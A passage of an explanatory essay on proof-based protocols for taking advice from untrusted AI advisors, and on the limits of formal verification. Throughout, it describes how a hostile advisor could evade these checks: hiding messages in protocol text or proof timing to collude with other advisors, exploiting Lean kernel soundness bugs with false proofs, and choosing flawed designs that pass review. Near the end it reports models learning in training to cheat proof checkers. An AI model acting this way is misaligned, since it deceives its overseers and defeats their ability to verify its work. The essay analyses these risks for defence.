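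A larger drawback of the short list is that people have to do most of the inventing. While developing their system, Wen and colleagues found that agents made much less progress when given specific ideas Claude had generated in advance than when given loosely described directions. Agents also did worse with a fixed sequence of research steps than without one. These were preliminary trials on a different kind of problem, but they suggest that limiting an AI's freedom to make it safer would also remove much of its value as a designer.

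Advisors at different levels should not be able to message each other, and Wyeth doesn't expect any reasonable version of the scheme to allow it. Banning messages makes bargaining harder, but advisors that already share a goal can still help each other without communicating. The ban also has to cover the protocol itself, because a designer free to write several pages of rules could hide a message there for the advisor that will later follow them. Having the designer choose from a list of ten protocols instead would limit the message to about 3.3 bits.

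The drawback is that knowledge doesn't pass easily from one level to the next. An advisor that has spent months on the engineer's software can't brief its successor, so she has to decide what to pass on. Copies working at the same level could still cooperate, as the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem did, but she would have to treat the whole team as a single advisor.

Wyeth says the principal shouldn't let an advisor design the next layer autonomously, and he would set very strict requirements on which advice about protocol design she reads. The engineer might have one advisor supply the proofs and a separately trained one look for flaws, then decide herself.

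MASTA offers some support for dividing the work. One agent models the protocol, another writes the security goals, and a third uses Tamarin's verdicts to decide what needs fixing. When Xiao and colleagues removed the third agent and let the others judge their own work, the scores for security goals, verdicts and detected flaws all fell to zero on the five protocols they tested. However, all the agents ran on the same language model. The experiment shows that dividing the work helps with unintentional mistakes, but doesn't test whether it would prevent collusion.

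Reviewers also can't make up for giving the designer too many designs to choose from. Suppose three honest reviewers each miss half of all flaws, independently, so one flaw in eight gets past all three. If a hostile designer can identify the flaws they miss and has 1,000 designs to choose from, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, it has about a 71% chance of finding a flawed design that passes review. With ten designs, the chance is 1.2%.

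A hostile reviewer could reject every design except the one it wanted. The engineer should therefore accept an objection only if the reviewer can demonstrate the flaw, which means ignoring some warnings that are true but hard to demonstrate. Each reviewer also needs its own training run and restrictions. Wyeth acknowledges that strict limits on design advice would greatly slow the chain. If they added six months to each round, a chain of ten rounds would take five years longer.

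## Whether harm can be stated precisely enough to prove its absence

If the engineer locks her specification before any advisor starts work, she has to decide what it should rule out. Ideally it would rule out harmful advice. Some critics of ARAD think nobody could write such a specification, because a definition of harm would have to cover everything people care about and everything that might affect it.

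### The objection, and Wyeth's reply

Wyeth's proposal originally promised a mathematical guarantee that no advice the principal chose to use could harm her. One reader thought this completely impractical because human values are messy and fragile, and change when people reflect on them. The reader guessed that the shortest description of them is the human genome, at nearly a gigabyte, and that a form usable in a proof would be much larger. Another reader argued that proving real-world advice harmless requires either a perfect model of the world or a proof that the advisor has good goals, which is one of the hardest parts of alignment.

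Wyeth replied that nobody has to specify human values. The theorem only has to show that the principal doesn't lose, judged by her own values, and the proof should work for any principal. He also agreed to add "in expectation" to his promise.

Wyeth and Demski don't write such a theorem out, but a simple version is short. Let a₀ be the principal's fallback, which is whatever she would do without advice. Let w stand for the mathematical facts she can't work out herself, such as which of the ten numbers in the dollar game pass. V(a, w) is the value she would expect from action a if she knew w. Her rule is to give up the fallback for another action a only if

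V(a, w) ≥ V(a₀, w)

for every w that the advisor's checked proofs leave open. The theorem is that her choice is then worth at least as much as her fallback, whatever V is and whatever the advisor does. The proof takes one step: a sound checker never rules out the truth, so the real w is among the cases she compared.

This rule is why seven confirmed passes were enough in the dollar game. The proof doesn't need the gigabyte of human values, because V can be any function. The rule would also have stopped the engineer from taking her intrusion alarm offline when its proof failed to arrive, since switching it off can be worse than leaving it on.

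### What the theorem still assumes

Wyeth's reply therefore deals with the objection about values. But V has to describe the world as well as what the principal wants from it. Suppose the engineer receives a valid proof that a backup program always copies a file before deleting it, and she switches to that program. She overestimates what the proof is worth because she hasn't noticed that the copies go to a disk in the same room, where one fire could destroy everything.

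Mistakes like this are tolerable with an honest advisor, but a hostile one can exploit them. Suppose she asks for proofs about 100 changes and adopts every change whose proof she receives. She is right that 95 of them would help, but the other five would do damage she has overlooked. If all the gains and losses are the same size, an honest advisor that proves all 100 leaves her 90 units better off. A hostile advisor that sees her mistakes can choose to prove only the five harmful changes, leaving her 5 units worse off. The theorem still holds for V as she estimated it, but not for what she cares about.

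The fallback also has to stay available. If she waits a month for proofs while someone attacks her network, she may no longer be able to do what she would have done at the start.

A definition of harm also has to specify which values count if the principal's values change. One reader of the proposal described shedding a lot of conditioning and state propaganda, and now differing considerably from their past self. A theorem built on the earlier values might class that change as harm, while one built on the later values would allow any advice that left her content, including brainwashing. The strict proof channel mostly avoids this problem because the principal never reads what the advisor wrote.

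The theorem protects only the principal, even one who intends to harm others. One reader raised this point, noting that Stalin and Pol Pot were human too, and wanted the AI to answer to society as well as to its user. Wyeth replied that the protocol could include such restrictions. However, someone would have to specify them, which brings back part of the problem of defining harm.

### Harm compared with what?

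A standard way to define harm is to compare an action with an alternative. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a version in which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it.

This works well enough with two options, but with three the comparisons can form a cycle, as Sawant and Stensrud show in *Counterfactual Harm* (2025). In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. To see how this can happen, suppose the patients fall into three equal groups. The table gives invented numbers for the years of good health that each treatment would bring them.

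| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "harm rate" for the share of people whom one action leaves worse off than another would have. Suppose switching everyone from treatment A to B helps two groups and harms one, and the same is true of switching from B to C and from C back to A. A doctor who compared the treatments only by harm rate could keep switching forever.

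Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition based on expected utility, which gives each treatment a single number and so can't rank treatments in a circle. Here all three treatments average two years, so they tie. Wyeth's theorem also compares expected values, so it avoids this problem too. But a plan that ruins a few people to benefit many can still have a good average, unless V counts that against the plan.

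*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and finds no formal definition of the "severe harm" the case is meant to rule out. The reviewers would expect a medical safety case to name specific patient outcomes, which people know how to record, and an automotive one to use a scale of injuries. DeepMind has said elsewhere that it leaves the exact threshold unspecified because society should decide it. That may be right politically, but a proof that the system stays below the threshold can't be written until someone specifies it.

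### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious programme tries to model the world directly. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a proof, open to audit, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

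For an AI that balances a power grid, the world model might be a set of equations for how voltage responds to switching. The specification might require the chance of the voltage leaving a safe range in the next hour to stay below one in a million.

Dalrymple directed an attempt to build this at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

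The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled funding for a team to develop specialised machine learning because general models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. The agency then dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann took over as director, and she writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

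The new targets are much easier to specify. Dalrymple's leading candidate in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems such as power grids and air traffic control. This kind of work has a good precedent in an American defence project, cited by Ammann, in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter.

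The thesis still involves harm, since one type of specification it envisages is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This resembles the fallback in Wyeth's theorem, and people must decide which outcomes are harmful. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

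### Dickson's five limitations

The most detailed criticism of this programme is a 2024 post by Andrew Dickson, which lists five limitations. Steve Omohundro replied at length in the comments. He and Max Tegmark had argued that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI.

Dickson first points out that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal tools to show that software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in a Mars mission, so the other 80% would remain even if the software were perfect. Dickson concludes that the best anyone can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation of physical behaviour over a short period.

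Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges, many of which have lasted for centuries. He argued that engineers know when their models are valid, and that if they wrote their design rules in Lean, anyone could check that a new bridge followed them. Another participant replied that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could easily design one that obeyed every rule, because the rules assume an honest designer. Omohundro accepted that current practice probably wouldn't survive a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of attackers. Such proofs would be a real improvement, but someone has to list what the attackers can do, and an advisor smarter than that person may find something missing from the list.

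The second limitation is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells over a period of years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Omohundro answered that the machine doesn't need to recognise dangerous DNA. It could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that had approved it, and erase its own keys if anyone tampered with it. Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the advocates had made. It looks possible to prove that the machine follows the signature rule, at least for its software. But the proof would only show that the machine refuses unsigned sequences, and the people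 who sign would still have to know which sequences are harmful.

Dickson's third objection is that even a perfect model needs data about how things stand at the start. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. Omohundro's best answer came in reply to someone else, who had argued that complex systems are too hard to predict far ahead. He observed that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. The total energy of a weight on a spring stays constant, so if the energy is at most E and the spring's stiffness is k, the weight will never move further than

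√(2E/k)

from its resting point. This holds for as long as nothing disturbs the system, and nobody has to know where the weight started. The other participant doubted that anything so neat exists for a mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but thought that people could still prove that a system stays within set limits.

Dickson's fourth limitation is that AI will not help enough until it is too late. He accepted that AI would be useful for proving theorems, but saw little sign that it would soon help with models and specifications, on which experts had already spent millions of hours. Omohundro relayed predictions that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has far surpassed that level but has progressed more slowly on specifications, so this part of Dickson's argument has held up fairly well.

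Lastly, Dickson asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the system matches the one in the proof. Omohundro suggested tamper-resistant hardware and verified records of how each component was made and maintained. Ammann lists the same difficulty among the programme's open problems. The difficulty is less serious for ARAD's proof channel, because the principal runs the checker on her own computer and never needs a proof about the advisor.

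### Moving the problem into the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, reaches similar conclusions in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that even a language model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. Treating the model's numbers as exact doesn't help, because computers round them. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1.

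This objection doesn't affect ARAD much, because the protocol treats the advisor as a black box and proves nothing about its parameters. His next objection, which does affect ARAD, is that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. In Wyeth's theorem the world model is hidden inside V, so the principal has to judge for herself whether it matches reality.

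Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software could replace general AI. Ordinary software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and a user can turn a question-answering tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. He still wants verification to be one of several safety methods, and objects mainly to exaggerated claims about it.

### A theorem about what no verifier can prove

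These are practical objections, but Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

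Let x record an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow, and let P(x) mean that the output obeys the policy. Hasan proves that, for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose it could. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of this form, and print the x that the proof mentions. That program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits but still prints x, so the system has proved something false.

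Hasan is wrong to conclude that no fixed verifier can certify every output that obeys the policy once complexity passes some threshold. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the claim that x is complex is unprovable for large n, but a verifier doesn't need to prove it. Suppose the policy is that a self-driving car must never set its speed above 30 kilometres an hour. The camera images in x can be as complex as the world outside, but the verifier can certify every output that obeys this policy just by comparing one number with 30.

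Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof, which is close to what ARAD does. But a fixed checker has to accept those proofs, so if his conclusion were right, it would rule out this recommendation too.

Verification does have limits of this kind, since no method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever write to a given file. But Omohundro argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design systems with verification in mind. The same applies to a protocol in which the principal rejects any design that arrives without a proof. She may miss some safe designs that nobody can prove safe, but she never has to use an unproved one.

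### Which properties can go into a specification

A proof's usefulness to the principal depends heavily on which property she asks to have proved. The table starts with the property that is easiest to state.

| Property | What the specification must define | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A program never writes to a given file | The file, and every operation that can write to it | Whether the real computer behaves like the model |
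| A message carries at most k bits | A list of at most 2^k possible messages | Whether the list covers every way to send information, and what the recipient will do |
| A DNA machine makes only signed sequences | A valid signature | Whether the signers approve the right sequences |
| Advice never leaves the principal below her fallback | The fallback and her decision rule | Whether V is accurate, and whether the fallback remains available |
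| A plan does no harm | Who counts, over what period, by what values, and how the world responds | Nearly everything |

Unlike the first three properties, which concern what a system does, the last concerns everything that happens afterwards. The difference matters even when only software is involved. One participant in the discussion of Dickson's post thought it feasible to prove that a program behaves as its author wants, but it is harder to prove that the program poses no threat to anything else. It might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact.

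Omohundro would instead prove that the server is secure against attack. This replaces one impossible statement with many manageable ones, but leaves any server without such a proof exposed. It also doesn't address an AI that avoids existing infrastructure and secretly builds its own, a possibility Omohundro considers "potentially huge".

For the last row of the table, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing without a mathematical definition of harm. Designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language. An AI trained only to make accurate predictions then estimates how likely the event is if the system gives a particular answer and if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount. This rule is strictest about harmful events that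 would otherwise be unlikely, because raising the probability from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous when used this way. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would reward that. But they measure harm by what an ideal reasoner would believe given the training data, which may differ from what is true. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. They also acknowledge that a predictor skilled with language may not attach the intended meaning to a statement. The engineer could describe a harmful event in a sentence, but she would have to trust the predictor to interpret it as she does.

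## Attacks that a correct proof does not cover

Suppose the engineer chooses a property she can state exactly, such as "no accepted repair lets a program read a customer's files without permission." Her advisor proves that her protocol guarantees this property, and Lean checks every step of the proof. A proof checked only on paper may be wrong, as the first version of the theorem on prover-estimator debate was. With the steps verified, anyone who wants the files has to attack one of the proof's assumptions.

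Computer scientists call the things a proof takes for granted its trusted computing base. For someone relying on a proof to protect her files, this base consists of the wording of the theorem, the proof checker, the mathematical model of the system, the ordinary code around the verified part, the hardware, and her own understanding of the result. If any of these is wrong, even a true theorem may not protect the files.

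### Properties missing from the theorem

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 standard, it exchanges messages with the access point to agree on a secret key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms both identities. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which undermines the encryption. Both proved properties still held during the attack, but the proofs didn't cover when a device should install its key.

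*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar gap in IronFleet, a verified system that keeps several servers in agreement. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice. IronFleet's code discarded the duplicates, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If a bank ran that version, a customer could pay the same bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider discarding duplicates part of correct behaviour.

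A specification can also contain mistakes. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, cryptographic libraries that the company Cryspen had partly verified. Four were in the verified specification and proof code. These included a wrong constant and a missing step for ML-KEM, a new US standard designed to resist quantum computers.

### A safety condition that checks nothing

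*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) assumes nothing about the AI, so its approach would suit a principal with an untrusted advisor. It verifies the framework, the software that carries out an AI agent's actions, and lets the AI choose any action at any time. The paper applies this to PocketFlow, a small framework with four types of action, and proves that an agent using it can read files only inside its own workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof covers every sequence of actions, so it holds however capable the agent is.

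Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. A model that can see a program may write a specification that just describes what the program does, so Moon and Varshney had the models write the safety condition from a standard template, without seeing the program. They then ran automatic tests on the results, one that removed the substance of the proof and another that planted a plausible error in it. Verification had to fail in both cases.

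In a comparison run, the model could also see the program. One of the two example agents looked up documents before answering, and the template had no field for this. The model that could see the program identified the mismatch and left the nearest field empty. A condition such as "every file on the list is inside the workspace" is then always true, because the list is always empty. The specification passed the verifier and all the tests, but nothing monitored what the agent retrieved. The model that couldn't see the program used the nearest field as a stand-in, which at least gave the condition something to check.

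People make this mistake too. Fonseca and colleagues found a test program that was supposed to confirm that a photo had arrived whenever the post about it had arrived. The program checked for the post again instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

Moon and Varshney suggest checking that every safety condition applies to something in at least one state the system can reach. The engineer could also ask for an example of behaviour that each condition would reject. This takes little effort, and she can judge the examples herself. However, the examples won't reveal a condition that works for most files but misses a few, the kind of flaw a careful adversary would aim for.

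### Errors in the proof checker

Any bug that lets Lean's kernel accept a false theorem puts everything that relies on the kernel in doubt. Several such bugs became known in the summer of 2026.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Kumar produced it with AI assistance and used it to publicise a company that relies on a different checker. Both Lean and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the disproof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers released a fix within about an hour of the report, according to their postmortem, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

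According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the checker Nanoda did not share the fault in Lean's kernel, but it had an unrelated fault of its own, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The kernel fault also affected comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

Running two proof checkers is a good defence against accidental errors. If each wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand and their errors are independent, both accept only one in a million. But an attacker who knows a bug in each can write a proof that exploits both, so the one-in-a-million estimate does not apply to deliberate attacks.

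More fixes followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) credits OpenAI's internal models with finding one bug, which an OpenAI agent used to build two different false proofs. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another bug fixed in the same release. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more of this. In a comment quoted by Openwall (2026), a computer security site, he wrote that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

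Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not only in Lean. Bugs can also lie outside the kernel. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues found that IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's messages too early. If the proof search crashed, the tool reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false.

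A proof can also bring in an extra assumption even when the kernel has no fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a false proof of a few lines that Lean marked as checked. Lean had two versions of a function that cuts out a piece of text, a logical definition for use in proofs and compiled code for speed. The two disagreed on one extreme input, so the same piece of text could be proved both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

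The trick worked only because the proof relied on trusting the compiled code, an assumption Lean records as an additional axiom. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen it. The engineer should therefore decide in advance which axioms she allows and have software reject any proof that uses another.

### Attackers and signals missing from the model

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers on a network confirm each other's identity. Researchers later analyzed it using a logic designed for such protocols and concluded that it worked. In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest participant could impersonate one honest user to another. The earlier analysis was valid, but it depended on the assumption that every participant was honest. A proof about ARAD could not rely on that assumption, because the party under suspicion always takes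 part.

A model can also leave out ways information travels. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that theirs does not represent timing, side channels or several processes running at once. One can calculate how much timing could matter in the one-bit proof channel.

Suppose the engineer asks for 100 proofs and gives her advisor 1,024 seconds, about 17 minutes, for each. If she learns only whether each proof passed, the advisor can send at most 100 bits. But suppose her log also shows the second at which each pass arrived. Each request then has 1,025 possible outcomes, made up of 1,024 arrival times and silence. The advisor can now send

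100 × log₂ 1,025 ≈ 1,000 bits

which is enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text. If the log recorded milliseconds, the figure would be about 2,000 bits.

The theorem that limits the advisor to 100 bits is still true, because it counts only passes and failures. The engineer would probably never notice a message hidden in the delays, but another AI that reads the log might. Two advisors could then communicate despite the ban on messages between levels.

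She can restore the bound by having the checker hold every result until the 17 minutes are up. Each request then has two outcomes again, and the total falls back to 100 bits. But 100 requests would take over 28 hours, even if the advisor answers instantly. As a compromise, the checker could release results at four fixed times in each period, which gives five outcomes per request and a total of about 232 bits.

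The deadline has to include the time spent checking, since an advisor could otherwise send a signal by choosing a proof that takes longer to check. Fixed release times don't block other side channels, such as the checker's memory use or the computer's power consumption.

### The code around the verified part

Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar, which also keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. The other 11 involved the layer that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, including the library and runtime it depends on. The components with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

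Most of these bugs came from reasonable-looking assumptions about the outside world:

- Verdi expected the operating system to deliver each request in one piece, and crashed when a request arrived in parts.
- Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data.
- Chapar's algorithm assumed a network that never loses or repeats messages, but its code used a method of sending them that can do both.

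In one case, code generated from a verified program crashed when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. A function ran out of memory while listing what the server had missed. The verification did not cover how much memory the function would need.

A more recent example is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that an AI translated into Lean and proved correct. The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing the program on large numbers of unusual inputs. The tests revealed a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the fix for the runtime. The theorem also covers only data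 that the program compressed itself, but an attacker would supply a file made some other way.

Nine of the 13 vulnerabilities that Kobeissi describes were in unverified code. In one, different versions of the code used different byte orders, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

The program that people run can also differ from the version that the proof describes. Developers often write a program in an ordinary language and use a tool to translate it for the verifier. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examines hax, which translates Rust programs in 35 stages, and finds that some of its changes distort details that matter for security. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* recommends writing the program in the proof assistant's own language, so that only the compiler can introduce a difference. The zlib project did this, and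 its most serious flaw was in the runtime.

### Hardware

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced in 2009 that they had proved that its code does what its specification requires. Their list of assumptions included a correct compiler, correct hand-written assembly code and correctly working hardware. Moon and Varshney exclude hardware faults in the same way, and describe this as a standard limitation of all formal verification.

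Attackers can also cause such faults deliberately. Rowhammer, for example, is an attack that breaks the assumption that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. The amount of memory in a computer can also matter. One of the bugs that Lean's developers fixed in August could lead the kernel to accept a contradiction, but only on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, where a counter in the kernel could overflow. The bug did not affect checkers that don't use Lean's runtime.

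The engineer can reduce this risk by running different checkers on different kinds of computer. As with the false Collatz proof, this makes an attack harder but doesn't rule out one that works on all of them.

### What people take a proof to mean

The engineer may also misunderstand a sound result. Fonseca and colleagues admit that they did not at first realise that IronFleet's specification allowed duplicate requests, although they were experts studying it closely. They and the developers used the same technical term for the guarantee but disagreed about what it included.

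Cryspen and Kobeissi have had a more heated version of this dispute. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, quotes and rejects Cryspen's statement that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Kobeissi's paper now lists the four vulnerabilities in the specification and proof code. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since by one definition a program that faithfully follows a wrong specification contains no error, even though it can still expose customers' messages.

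Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. The two projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had verified and how regularly they reran the proofs. The engineer could list the assumptions behind each theorem she relies on, with the name of the person who checked each one, so that she can see which assumptions still need checking.

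### What verification prevents

The best evidence that proofs still make a difference despite these failures comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can silently change what a program does. Yang and colleagues generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the results. If two compiled versions of the same program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

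Tests of 11 compilers included CompCert, whose core has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of a program. The tests found six bugs in CompCert's unverified first stage that silently produced wrong code. Two more bugs arose because the model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, but another program caught those errors before they did any harm.

Testing that used about six years of processor time found no bugs in CompCert's verified core. The tests were particularly good at finding bugs in the middle stage of compilation, which rewrites programs to run faster, and they found such bugs in every other compiler tested. Their absence from CompCert is therefore strong evidence that the proof made a difference. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports of errors outside the verified core by extending the proof to part of the stage where they had occurred.

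Fonseca and colleagues got a similar result. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in how the three systems implemented their core protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, and found none. In one year, people reported 12 such errors in four similar systems without proofs. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but each system had at least one such error.

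Verification also shows developers where to test. Fonseca and colleagues found that the bugs clustered around the edges of the verified code, so they built tests for those areas that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

One explanation for the success of verification is that it provides double protection. A verified component fails only if its developers make a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. Suppose a program has a serious flaw 10% of the time, and verification misses such a flaw 1% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, only 0.1% of programs have a serious flaw that verification misses.

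### Whether a stronger adversary changes this

That calculation assumes the mistakes are accidental. An advisor that writes the program and knows about a bug in the verifier can give the program a flaw that the bug hides, just as a hostile designer can pick a flawed protocol from many with valid proofs. The compiler tests don't rule this out either, because they used random programs rather than programs written to defeat CompCert.

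Moon and Varshney argue that greater ability does not help an AI against the verified part of a system. Their proof covers every action the AI can take through the framework, so an attack can succeed only where the formal model differs from the running system or the specification omits something. Those gaps are in ordinary software and its description, which people can inspect and repair, and they don't grow as the AI improves.

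This is true of the number of gaps, but a stronger AI will find more of them. Suppose a system has 20 exploitable flaws and verification removes 18. The table shows an attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw, assuming it finds each one independently with the given probability.

| Chance of finding each flaw | 20 flaws, before verification | 2 flaws, after verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 2% |
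| 10% | 88% | 19% |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 75% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, verification cuts the weakest attacker's chance of success to about a ninth of what it was, but the strongest attacker still succeeds three times out of four. Against the strongest attacker, the last two flaws matter more than the first 18. The example suggests that ordinary testing will overstate how much a proof protects a principal from an advisor much more capable than the testers.

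Defenders can use AI too, and the reports from OpenAI's models led to permanent repairs in Lean. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, but think better design could eventually reverse this. As with hardness assumptions, though, each new advisor in ARAD is more capable than whatever last searched for flaws, so it may find some that were missed.

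Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether someone will publish a flawed AI-written Lean proof within a year that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max, who has worked in formal methods and security, predicts that this will happen. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools, bets against it. Both expect AI systems to find and exploit more bugs in Lean, but they disagree about whether people will notice in time.

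Max's main reason is that developers reward AI systems in training for proofs that Lean accepts. Such training often produces systems that cheat, and Max isn't sure whether OpenAI's models found all of their Lean bugs on purpose or came across some while cheating in training. The concern also applies to ARAD, where an honest advisor could learn in training to exploit a bug in the checker, just as Tan's models learned to exploit weak specifications.

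Thomas replies that a false proof has to look normal however it is inspected. Experts can take an inert export, as they did with the Riemann proof, convert its definitions back into source code, and recompile them. The false Collatz proof failed that simple test. Thomas is more worried about an exploit hidden in an enormous proof, because AI systems can easily write 100 million lines, more than anyone can read.

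Thomas's case depends on people being able to examine the proof. Deleting each proof in the one-bit channel protects the principal from manipulation but also destroys the evidence that would expose a false proof. She could instead keep each proof in a sealed archive that only checking software can read, and recheck it whenever someone fixes a bug or writes a new checker. She might then learn that she had relied on a false theorem, though perhaps only after acting on it.

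The engineer can also give the advisor fewer ways to hide an exploit. Moon and Varshney note that their guarantee is strong when a framework allows only a few narrow types of action, and nearly useless if one of those types is running arbitrary commands. Lean's developers applied a similar idea in August when they made the kernel reject extremely large numbers by default, which keeps its arithmetic within a well-tested range. The engineer could limit the length of proofs and the Lean features they use. Some true statements would then have no acceptable proof, so she would more often have to interpret the advisor's failure to offer one.
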